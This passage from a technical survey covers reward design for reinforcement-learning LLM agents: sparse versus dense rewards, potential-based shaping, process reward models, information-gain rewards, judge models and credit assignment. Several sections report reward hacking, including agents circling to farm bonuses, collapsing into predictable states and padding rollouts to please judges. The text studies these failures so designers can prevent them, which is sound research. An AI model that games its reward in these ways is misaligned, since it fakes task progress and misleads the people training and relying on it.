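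Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the sparse run. They attribute 25% to the dense reward's effect on turns that had little to do with success, and 5% to turns that the combined rewards pushed in the wrong direction. Lookups, for example, were equally common in successful and failed rollouts. The 0.3 points gave lookups an average advantage of +0.05, but adding the outcome's advantage lowered this to −0.65, so training discouraged lookups that the agent needed.

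These percentages are rough estimates because no published run uses the same dense reward at the higher learning rate. The sparse run also lasted only 60 steps, compared with 187 for the dense run, and a smaller model's results with the sparse reward declined after step 70. The sparse reward may not have scored only the outcome. Modecrua and colleagues report that it had no effect on lookups, but a pure outcome reward gives every turn in a rollout, including lookups, the same advantage.

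Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, uses recorded rollouts to set the dense reward. A program sorts the turns into types, such as lookups and errors, and measures how strongly each type correlates with success. It sets each type's reward in proportion to that correlation, or to 0 if the correlation is weak. The designer then checks that the resulting advantages have the intended sign and repeats the process if they don't. For the airline tasks, the reward for lookups went from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for unneeded database changes went from 0.1 to −0.1. With these values and a new way of computing advantages, the model reached a 69.5% success rate. It succeeded three more times in 200 attempts than with the sparse reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

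Wei and colleagues trained WebAgent-R1 only with the 0-or-1 reward and mention rewards for intermediate steps as a possible extension. Their results show that a sparse reward can work after a warm start. Modecrua and colleagues also cite WebAgent-R1 as evidence that sparse rewards beat dense ones on web tasks, but the results don't show this.

Dense rewards did help the search agents that Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*. One 7-billion-parameter model played several roles, including planning, searching, summarising and answering. After each search during training, the model wrote a provisional answer, and a program computed its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the true answer. The roles involved in the search received a reward equal to the change in that score. They received 0.5 if the search raised the score from 0.2 to 0.7, and 0 if it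 left the score unchanged.

When Chen and colleagues replaced these rewards with the F1 score of the final answer alone, the average fell by 3.9 points, to 54.7, on questions that need one fact. It fell by 15.2 points, to 28.5, on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. They used PPO in both cases, so PPO's learned value estimate did not make the turn rewards unnecessary. The change also removed the separate rewards for planning and answering, so the drops cannot be attributed to the loss of the search reward alone.

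### Why the results differ

Task length matters, most clearly for the search agents. With the same model and the same kind of reward, the loss was about four times larger on questions that needed several facts. The starting pass rate matters too. The airline agent already solved 58% of its tasks, so a dense reward had less to add. If all tasks were equally hard, only about 14% of its groups of four would lack a signal. On SWE-Gym, where the agent started at 4%, partial credit for passing tests made a much larger difference.

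The dense rewards in these studies also differed greatly in quality. Chen and colleagues compared each provisional answer with the true one, so the reward directly measured whether a search had helped. This requires a stored answer and an extra model call after every search. In the airline study, the agent earned points for lookups whether or not they helped. Dense rewards can work in customer service, though. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found that a graded reward raised an agent's score on τ²-bench while a 0-or-1 reward lowered it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on computing and mathematics tasks, training improved the agent only when a progress reward was added.

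A designer who doesn't fully trust a dense reward can limit its influence. *RSPO* (2026) uses dense rewards to guide part of the exploration but updates the final policy with the outcome reward. The dense reward then affects which rollouts the agent learns from, but not which of them count as good.

The algorithm and tuning can affect results as much as the choice of reward. Modecrua and colleagues' airline model scored only 54% with ordinary GRPO and a sparse reward, the same as with their other algorithm and the dense reward. In TextWorld, the middle reward gave 29% with PPO and 55% with RLOO. A comparison of two rewards is therefore convincing only if both get the same amount of tuning, preferably with several training runs each.

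### A decision rule

The thresholds below are rough, but the order matters because the early steps are cheaper than designing a new reward.

1. Run one group of rollouts on each of about 100 tasks and remove the tasks that turn out to be broken.
2. If all rollouts succeed in most groups, find harder tasks.
3. If all rollouts fail in more than half of the groups, try easier tasks or a warm start, then count again. If neither is available or the share stays high, add partial credit or a progress reward.
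4. If at least a third of the groups are mixed, train with the outcome reward alone and watch the score on separate tasks. Keep this reward as long as the score rises at an acceptable cost.
5. If the score stalls, try a few learning rates and, if memory allows, a learned value estimate. If that doesn't help, add a progress reward and compare it with the best outcome-only run.

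## Turning progress into a reward

The simplest progress reward is a bonus for every step that looks useful. To exchange the keyboard, an agent must first find the order and the replacement, so a designer might add 0.1 to the reward for each lookup. An agent that makes the exchange after five lookups then earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an agent that makes 20 lookups and exchanges nothing earns 2. Every lookup also earns the bonus, whereas an exchange earns a reward only if it is correct, so the agent will probably learn to keep looking things up until it reaches the limit on tool calls. Capping the bonus at five lookups would prevent this, but five irrelevant lookups would still earn 0.5, half the reward for a correct exchange.

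### Two early failures

The best-known case is CoastRunners, the boat race mentioned earlier, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI trained an agent on the game in 2016. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

In CoastRunners, the points were the whole reward, but a bonus added to a sensible objective can fail in the same way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, earning the bonus on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

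Both agents could return to the same situation repeatedly and collect more reward each time. To prevent this, moving away from the goal has to subtract as much reward as moving towards it added.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed one that avoids them. The designer gives every state a number, the potential $\Phi$, that expresses how far the task has come. In the shop, a state consists of the database and everything that has happened in the conversation. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

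$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $t$ turns later has weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 1$, all turns count equally, and the bonus is the change in potential. An agent that rides in a circle then earns no net bonus, because it ends each lap at the potential where it began.

The bonus also leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a rollout passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

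$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the bonus shifts the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) gives this result for agents with a fixed number of steps and no discount.

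Suppose the potential of the keyboard exchange is 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has found the order and 0.6 once it has found the replacement. The discount is 0.9, and the agent wastes one turn repeating a lookup.

| Turn | Potential before and after | Bonus | Task reward | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the order | 0 → 0.3 | +0.27 | 0 | 1 | 0.270 |
| 2. Finds the replacement | 0.3 → 0.6 | +0.24 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
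| 3. Repeats a lookup | 0.6 → 0.6 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.049 |
| 4. Makes the exchange | 0.6 → 0 | −0.60 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.292 |

The contributions add up to 0.729. Without any bonus, a reward of 1 on the fourth turn is also worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The bonus gives the agent feedback earlier without changing the total.

### When the guarantee holds

The potentials cancel only if the bonus and the total use the same discount. Suppose the bonus is the plain change in potential, while the algorithm discounts each turn by a factor of 0.9. An agent that finds the replacement and gives up on the third turn then earns a total of 0.3 + 0.27 − 0.486 = 0.084. Stalling for 20 turns before giving up raises that total to 0.51, because the final loss of potential is discounted more heavily.

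The final state must also have a potential of 0, however the rollout ends. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, add the practical rule that the potential should stay below the reward for success. In the table, the last turn gives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the potential before the exchange were 1.5, that reward would be −0.5, and an agent that had not yet learned to look ahead would avoid finishing.

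Finally, the bonus must depend only on the potentials of the two states. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for a kind of action, such as checking one's work, can change which policy is best, because the agent may earn reward from checks it doesn't need. Ng and colleagues show that any bonus of a different form can lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) state exactly what the designer would have to know: in every situation, each action that maximises the progress reward also maximises the outcome. Anyone who could check this would already know the best actions, so the potential form is useful because it doesn't require the check.

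The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. Müller and Kudenko rely on this in simulated robot tasks, where a small vision-language model compares pairs of images and a second model learns the potential from those comparisons. In theory, the errors in these comparisons only reduce the speed-up. The guarantee is weaker in practice because it applies to the best possible policy, and a limited training run may stop at a different one.

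### Why the bonus cancels under GRPO

GRPO compares the total rewards of whole rollouts that start from the same state. With no discount and a final potential of 0, the progress reward adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every total. Subtracting the group's mean removes this term, so the progress reward has no effect. If all four attempts at the exchange fail, all four advantages are 0, even if only one attempt found the replacement.

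Giving each turn its own credit changes this. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token output in which the potential rises from 0 to 1 after the first token and returns to 0 after the second. Spreading the total change over both tokens gives each a credit of 0, while crediting each token with its own change gives the first +1 and the second −1.

Even then, the effect depends on how many later rewards are included in a turn's credit. If it includes all of them until the end of the rollout, the later potentials cancel again, leaving the outcome minus the potential at the start of the turn. With a success worth 1, a turn that began at a potential of 0.6 gets a credit of 0.4, and one that began at 0.1 gets 0.9. The potential then works like a rough value estimate, which can reduce noise when some rollouts succeed. When all of them fail, the credit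 depends only on the potential at the start of the turn and not on what the agent did in it, so the agent still can't learn that finding the replacement was a good move.

To reward progress in failed rollouts, a designer therefore has to give up one of the conditions for the guarantee. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops the matching discount. It computes the bonus with $\gamma$ but discounts later turns by $\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 1$, the potentials cancel as before. At $\rho = 0$, each turn gets credit only for the change in potential on that turn. Values in between also give it some credit for progress soon afterwards.

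They base the potential on an ordered list of milestones, which they derive for each task from the task description and one successful demonstration. Each milestone has a value from 0 to 1. A 32-billion-parameter model, which they do not train for this purpose, then identifies which milestone the agent has reached. In a separate test, it identified the correct milestone in 87% of cases in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in 70% of cases in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

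Despite these errors, agents trained with the milestones beat agents trained with outcome-only GRPO in all six combinations of three models and two environments. Averaged over three training runs, the gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The outcome-only agents got one advantage per rollout and the milestone agents got one per turn, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the milestones themselves. *PGPO* (2026) needs no milestones because it estimates the potentials from statistics of the rollout group.

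### Building a potential from checkable stages

Hu and colleagues keep the matching discount but do not require the final potential to be 0. Each of their tasks has a hidden answer, so a program can check intermediate results as well as the final one. In one task, the agent must build a clean sales database from six months of messy retail files. The program checks nine stages, including whether the files are readable and whether the sales table and the totals computed from it are correct.

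Some stages require others. The links between tables, for example, require both the table of sales and the tables that describe customers and products. The potential of a state $s$ is

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\,\tilde{c}_v(s)$$

where $w_v$ is the weight of stage $v$, and the weights add up to 1. The program scores each stage from 0 to 1, and $\tilde{c}_v(s)$ is the lowest score among stage $v$ and all its prerequisites. If the links score 0.9 but the table of sales scores only 0.5, the links count as 0.5. Correct-looking totals built on a worthless table earn nothing, so the agent can't skip ahead to the easy stages.

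The reward for a whole rollout $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ passes}] + \lambda\,\Phi(s_T), \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

The first term is 1 if the agent submits a result that the verifier accepts, and 0 otherwise. A pass therefore earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25. The total depends only on the final state, much like the partial credit for passed tests described earlier, but the credit for single turns differs. Each turn receives $\lambda$ times its own change in potential, and the last turn also receives the 0 or 1. For each turn, the algorithm sums the rewards from that turn onward and subtracts the group's average at the same turn number.

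To check that this distinguishes failed rollouts from one another, Hu and colleagues collected 24 groups of eight attempts at the sales database, half from a 27-billion-parameter model before training and half after. All 192 attempts failed, so the outcome reward alone would have provided no training signal, but the final potentials differed within every group. One attempt by the trained model completed the database but never submitted it, which would have earned 0.25.

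The shop's database stays the same until the exchange, so the program would have to check the tool calls and messages instead. It could set the potential to 0.3 once the agent has opened the right order, and to 0.6 once it has proposed only the right replacement to the customer. Each milestone counts once, so 20 further lookups add no reward. Retrieving the replacement's record would be a poor milestone, because one catalogue call may return every variant whether or not the agent notices the right one. A wrong exchange should set the potential back to 0, because the shop can't undo it.

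### Small rewards can have large effects

When no rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO can cancel the 0.25 weight meant to keep progress well below success. Suppose four failed rollouts end with potentials of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 0.25, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. The advantages are also as large as those in a group with two successes and two failures.

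*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a severe failure of a progress reward. The agents predicted features of what they would see next, such as their location, and earned 0.1 times the change in their prediction score. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per rollout, while completing a household task in ALFWorld earned 10. All eleven runs that combined this bonus with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation still collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks, because they had settled into situations where nothing surprising happened.

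Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. Removing the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus, but no higher. Wang's bonus has the form of a change in potential, but the score depends on the agent's own predictions, not just the state of the task, so the guarantee did not apply. The algorithm also compared the rewards of single steps, where the limit on the total does not help.

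Hu and colleagues cite this result and argue that their reward is safe because the potential measures real progress. Before training, they test that the potential is 0 for the untouched files and for each of fourteen cheating attempts, which they also run against the verifier, and that it is 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the result. It must also rise along the reference solution and fall when the agent destroys finished work, for instance by overwriting a correct table. The program that measures progress shares no code with the verifier or the solvers. These tests make an exploit less likely, though an agent may still find a way to cheat that they don't cover.

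### What the progress reward added

Hu and colleagues took the 9-billion-parameter model from their verifier experiment, trained it with different rewards, and tested it five times on each of the same 18 tasks. The mean score in the table includes partial credit.

| Reward in training | Mean score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
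| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Outcome and change in potential | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| The same, averaged over whole rollouts | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Outcome and potential itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

The progress reward raised the mean score but hardly changed the number of full solutions. The difference between 6% and 7% is about one of 90 attempts, and the difference between 6% and 11% is two tasks instead of one. Each row comes from a single training run, so either difference could be chance. The agent may have learned mostly to get further on tasks it still can't finish, since a progress reward gives credit for that.

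The saving in compute is more convincing. The progress reward cut the compute for a training step from 16.7 to 9.0 GPU-hours, because far fewer groups had identical scores and needed replacing.

The last two rows show tests of the method's details. Late turns have less progress left to make, so comparing them with an average over whole rollouts makes them look worse than they are. Hu and colleagues avoid this by comparing turns with the same number across rollouts. Giving the potential itself as the reward at every turn, instead of its change, is a milder version of rewarding lookups, since an agent that stays in a good state receives the same reward repeatedly. The mean score was just as high with this reward, but the rollouts grew longer and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything.

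A 27-billion-parameter model trained with the progress reward on the full collection of tasks improved more clearly. It succeeded in 16% of its attempts, up from 12% for the untrained model, and solved five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three. These gains reflect the combined effect of the tasks and the reward.

### When partial work pays better than success

A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so a successful rollout always scores higher than a failed one, regardless of progress. But training maximises the average reward, which can be higher for a policy that never passes than for one that sometimes does. A policy that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.9 averages 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, while one that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125.

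The second policy would have to pass more than 18% of the time to earn more than the first. In general, a policy that never passes and has an average potential of $\bar\Phi$ beats any policy whose pass rate is below

$$\frac{\lambda\,\bar\Phi}{1+\lambda}$$

if that policy makes no progress when it fails. Hu and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for any two policies: with $\lambda = 0.25$, the reward can favour the less successful one only if their pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That is a wide margin for tasks that the untrained 27-billion-parameter model solves about 3% of the time. They did not tune $\lambda$. Their outcome-only run solved no more tasks than the run with the progress reward, so there is no sign that the reversal did harm, but with so few full solutions the test could easily have missed it.

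In the keyboard exchange, an agent that finds the replacement and stops there earns 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. If it makes the exchange, it earns 1.25 when the exchange is right and 0 when it is wrong, so attempting the exchange has a higher expected reward than stopping if the chance of success is above 12%. A shop might prefer a much higher threshold, because a wrong exchange can't be undone. Penalizing wrong exchanges would be a better way to raise the threshold than increasing $\lambda$, which would also increase the reward for unfinished work on every task.

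Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 reduces the break-even pass rate in the first example from 18% to about 4%. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, however, lowering $\lambda$ does not weaken the progress reward in groups where every rollout fails, so a designer who relies on a small weight should leave that division out. Another option is to drop the progress reward once the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the outcome alone. The timing may matter. In Wang's experiments, reducing the bonus gradually did not prevent the collapse, but removing it early, while success was still rising, did.

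### Training on the dense reward alone

The risk is greatest when the reward leaves out the outcome. *RSPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent this way in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The agent learned with GRPO from a dense reward alone. This reward came from a model trained on finished rollouts to score each step so that the scores added up to the final result. The agent's success rate rose at first and later fell, while its average dense reward kept rising.

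*RSPO* uses these scores only for exploration. It trains a copy of the agent on the dense reward for three updates, lets the copy attempt tasks, and stores the attempts with their actual outcomes in place of the dense rewards. The original agent then trains for three updates on outcomes only, with one eighth of each batch coming from the best stored attempts. The cycle then repeats with a fresh copy.

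This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter agent's success rate in WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6% with GRPO and from 57.3% to 69.3% with PPO. Each figure is an average of three training runs whose results varied by several points, so the GRPO gain alone would be weak evidence. But success rose in all twelve combinations of two model sizes, three algorithms and two environments, by 1.6 to 12 points.

The dense reward does seem to be responsible for the gains. When the copy trained on outcomes instead, success in WebShop was 64.1%, no better than ordinary GRPO. Picking the stored attempts at random instead of by their outcome cut success even further, to 12.8%, probably because most early attempts were failures. The comparison gives each method the same number of updates to the final agent, but it doesn't count the copy's training or its additional attempts.

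## Scoring single steps and spreading credit across turns

A milestone reward needs a program that recognises the milestones, but for many useful turns nobody can write one. If a customer asks for a keyboard "with a bit more feedback", the agent can search for clicky switches or ask what the customer means, and no database comparison shows which is better. To reward such turns, a designer needs a model to score them and must decide how much each score should count relative to the final result.

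### Predicting success after each action

A process reward model scores the steps of a rollout. In mathematics, it usually judges whether each step is correct. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that correctness is the wrong standard for agents, because a wrong click does little harm if the agent can go back. Its model predicts how likely the agent is to succeed after each action. The paper calls this prediction the action's promise, and it calls the change in promise from one action to the next progress.

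Suppose the model puts the keyboard exchange's chance of success at 50% after the agent identifies the customer, 60% after it opens the order, 85% after it finds the right replacement and 10% after it says that the shop stocks no such keyboard. The last three actions then have progress values of +0.10, +0.25 and −0.75.

The training loss for each step has one term for promise and one for progress:

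$$\mathcal{L}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2$$

Here $M_t$ is the model's prediction after action $t$, $\hat{Q}_t$ is the label it should match, and $\beta$ is 1. Both terms are zero when every prediction matches its label, so the progress term matters only because real predictions contain errors. It penalises errors that change from step to step more than an error that stays the same throughout the rollout.

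The usual way to get labels is to restart from every step, let the agent finish several times, and label the step 1 if any attempt succeeds. Xi and colleagues instead collect 16 ordinary rollouts per task and compute each label from the final outcome and the model's own predictions for later steps. Their method used about half as many tokens as the restart method in WebShop and about a third as many in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and the resulting models were slightly better.

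Most of Xi and colleagues' tests use the scores to choose actions, not to train the agent. In the widest search, the program kept the eight best partial rollouts at each step and tried eight continuations of each. With this search, a 3-billion-parameter agent completed 76% of 100 WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5% when a simpler process model did the scoring. In BabyAI, the two models' results differed by less than a point. Xi and colleagues also trained agents with PPO in two environments, where agents improved more steadily with their model than with the alternatives. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an earlier framework, also called AgentPRM, that lacks the progress term.

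The searches also show how an agent could exploit such a model. With a smaller agent and a scorer trained only to judge final outcomes, widening the search from four by four to eight by eight cut WebShop success from 18.5% to 8%. With more candidates, the scorer is more likely to overrate a bad one. AgentPRM's results kept improving at this width, but reinforcement learning explores far more widely, since it can change the agent's behaviour over thousands of rollouts. The predictions also describe the agent that produced the training data, so they become outdated as the agent learns.

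### Comparing the probabilities of two models

Two language models that assign different probabilities to the same action can also provide a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call their version iStar. After each batch, the outcome check sorts the rollouts into pairs of a better and a worse one. A second language model learns to make the better rollout of each pair more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the agent as it was before the update. The reward for action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$ is

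$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the earlier agent. With $\beta = 1$, an action that the second model considers twice as probable earns 0.69, and one it considers half as probable loses 0.69. Nobody labels the steps. The algorithm normalises these rewards across all steps in the group and adds them, with a weight, to the outcome advantage that every turn receives.

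With this addition, a 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 77.4% to 86.5%, averaged over three training runs. A rival method that compares actions taken in identical states reached 84.1%, but variation between runs could explain the 2.4-point gap between the two methods. iStar needs no extra rollouts, but it must train a second language model alongside the agent.

The second model is trained only on outcomes, so it gives credit to anything that tends to accompany success. If exchanges without confirmation succeed slightly more often, the model gives an unconfirmed exchange a higher step reward than a question to the customer. The step reward would then make the flaw in the outcome check worse, because it favors the exchange at the turn where the agent should have asked.

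Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compute a similar ratio without training anything. They compare a model that has already been through reinforcement learning with its reference model, an earlier version from before that training. Such training typically maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each action by $\exp(A^*/\beta)$, where $A^*$ is the action's advantage under that policy. Taking logarithms gives what they call the progress advantage:

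$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

This holds even if tools and customers respond unpredictably, because the advantage averages over what may happen next. But the proof assumes training found the best possible policy, which real training doesn't do. The advantage also depends on the reward the model's developer used, which may have little to do with exchanging keyboards.

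The score was still useful for choosing among finished rollouts. Oh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task in four benchmarks eight times. Choosing one of the eight attempts at random would give an average success rate of 54.7%, compared with 62.1% when choosing by progress advantage and 67.5% when choosing perfectly. Almost all of the gain over a single attempt without randomness came from WebShop and the airline tasks in τ²-bench. On the other two benchmarks, the score did no better than that single attempt.

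They also measured how often a successful rollout scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On the retail tasks, which include exchanges like the one for the keyboard, the progress advantage reached 0.66 to 0.72 for four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, reached 0.85 to 0.90 for three of them and 0.66 for the fourth. The progress advantage needs much less compute, only a pass through two existing models, but it depends on the averaging method and the reference model. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of averaging over tokens and steps for each use, although a single fixed choice still beat their other baselines. The reference model must be neither too similar to the trained model nor too different from it.

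The experiments did not test the progress advantage as a training reward. An agent trained on it could get a higher reward by exaggerating whatever the earlier training had made more common, including stock phrases and a certain style of reasoning.

### Measuring how much a tool result helps

If the designer has a stored answer, a model can measure how much each tool result raises the probability of that answer. This is called an information-gain reward. *CIGPO* (2026) defines it for agents that read evidence before answering a question:

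$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{\le t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_{<t})$$

Here $y^*$ is the right answer, $q$ is the question and $e_{\le t}$ is the evidence up to turn $t$. In the shop, the answer could be the replacement's item number. If a catalogue search raises its probability from 2% to 50%, the search earns log 25, or about 3.2. Repeating the search earns roughly 0, and a misleading result that then lowers the probability to 10% earns about −1.6. As with changes in potential, a series of turns that returns the probability to its starting value earns nothing in total.

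The logarithm can give large rewards for small increases when the starting probability is low. A rise from 0.01% to 1% earns 4.6, more than the useful search above. *CIGPO* scores the final answer by F1, which is at most 1, so a designer who uses this formula should check that the gains don't outweigh the final result. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) describes an earlier version, IGPO, which uses the change in the agent's own probability of the answer. This requires one more pass over the answer per turn. *CIGPO* uses a frozen reference model instead, so that the same evidence earns the same reward throughout training.

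*TSPO* (2026) uses no probabilities and rewards the turn in which the right answer first appears in the retrieved text. This takes almost no computation, but it also rewards a search that returns the whole catalogue. Information gain has a milder form of the same weakness. Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so a page that mentions the right item number in passing can make that number more probable. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) limits this risk by using the gain to choose which rollouts to favour and basing the reward on whether the final answer is correct.

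The evidence for these rewards is mixed. A similar reward helped Chen and colleagues' search agents considerably. But Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared search agents in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, and the agent trained with a method based on information gain answered 37.3% of questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for the one trained using PPO with an outcome reward. Only 56% of the information-gain agent's outputs had the correct format, so information gain itself may not be the cause of the lower score.

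### Asking a judge for a critique

A judge can assess a rollout when there is no stored answer, and it can also explain what went wrong. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, train an 8-billion-parameter judge called Agent-RRM. It reads a whole rollout and writes an analysis, a short critique and a score between 0 and 1. The agent's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}}$$

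where $R_{\text{rule}}$ depends on whether the final answer is correct and $R_{\text{model}}$ is the judge's score. The agent can also use the critique. It makes a first attempt, reads what the judge wrote about it and tries again. GRPO then compares all first and second attempts as one group. After training, the agent works without the judge.

An 8-billion-parameter agent trained without the judge solved 34.0% of the 103 text-only tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Adding the score raised this to 36.9%, which is three more tasks and could easily be chance. Adding the critique too raised it to 43.7%, ten more tasks than without the judge. The critique seems more useful than the score, though training with it also used twice as many attempts per task. Building the judge took 28,000 rollouts assessed by a larger model, then reinforcement learning on another 90,000.

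A correct rollout always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.3, so the judge's score can't rank a failure above a success. When every rollout fails, however, the judge's score determines all the advantages, and the small weight of 0.3 gives no more protection than it did for progress rewards. An agent could then learn to write reasoning that sounds careful. Agent-RRM isn't given the right answer, so it might also give a high score to reasoning that contains a false statement like the one in rollout C.

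Judges can score single turns too, but adding up the scores rewards the agent for padding its rollouts with safe, good-looking turns. Zhang describes PURE, a method that prevents this in mathematics. It values each step by the worst step still to come, so many good steps can't make up for a bad one.

### Crediting one turn or all of them

After the rollout or its turns are scored, the algorithm has to distribute the credit. Zhou and colleagues found that giving most of it to the turns that made progress worsened the agent's performance on retail tasks in τ²-bench.

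Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-14B attempt eight tasks six times each and trained several copies of the model on this one batch of rollouts. One copy learned from a reward of 0 or 1. The others learned from a graded reward, based on how far the database had moved towards the correct final state, and differed only in which turns received the rollout's advantage. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and tested every copy on 19 other tasks. The score is the average share of the required database changes that the agent got right.

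| Reward and distribution of credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| 0 or 1, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded, credit only for turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded, same concentration on random turns | 0.513 |

The graded reward helped mainly because fewer groups had identical scores. On average, 90% of groups gave a training signal with the graded reward, compared with 65% with the 0-or-1 reward. A reward with only three levels did almost as well, so fine grading wasn't necessary.

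Giving credit only for progress removed the benefit seen with uniform credit. The copy trained this way scored lower than the uniform-credit copy on all five seeds. It also completed fewer tasks, 34.0% compared with 40.3% for uniform credit and 36.7% for the untrained model.

The reason is that the check compares databases, so it registers progress only when the agent changes a record. In 98% of rollouts, all the progress fell on a single turn, usually the final change. But the agent needs a chain of five to eight calls to succeed. If only the keyboard exchange gets credit, the update doesn't reinforce the lookups that made it possible. Crediting one random turn also misses most of the chain, so it did about equally badly.

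Zhou and colleagues conclude that the concentration causes the harm, and that it hardly matters which turns receive the credit. The second claim has weaker support. The random version ran on only four seeds, where it beat the progress version by 0.014 (95% interval −0.07 to +0.10). With an interval that wide, choosing the right turns could still have a substantial benefit.

A second benchmark, BFCL V3, tests tool use over several turns and checks the state of the simulated services after each turn, but its checks cover only about two of the five or six necessary steps. With Qwen3-8B and eight seeds, crediting only the checked steps lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with uniform credit, and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4 points. The two results differed by 0.2 points, give or take 3.

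The effect also appeared in a model from another family, ToolACE-2-8B, which is based on Llama 3.1. It lost 4.8 points when credit went only to the checked steps, and its score fell in 29 of 32 seeds. Qwen3-4B, which completed the necessary chain of calls in only 24% of its rollouts, showed no clear difference. Neither did tests on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the graded reward gave too little signal.

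Uniform credit gives every turn the full advantage, so a rollout with ten turns receives ten times as much total credit as one where a single turn gets it all. In a further experiment with ToolACE-2-8B, Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of spreading credit from the effect of the larger total and found that both helped. With the total held equal, crediting one turn gave a success rate 4.8 points lower than crediting all turns, crediting the checked steps gave a rate 1.7 points lower, and crediting every tool call did about as well as crediting all turns. The larger total in ordinary uniform credit added another 3.3 points.

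These comparisons all cover one round of training on one batch, because after that each copy would collect different rollouts. They don't show that a 0-or-1 reward is harmful over a full training run. Modecrua and colleagues' airline agent and WebAgent-R1 both improved with sparse rewards over many updates, which let the noise in uniform credit average out. Concentrated credit has a more lasting problem, since a lookup that never receives credit is never directly reinforced, however long training continues.

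### When credit for single turns helps

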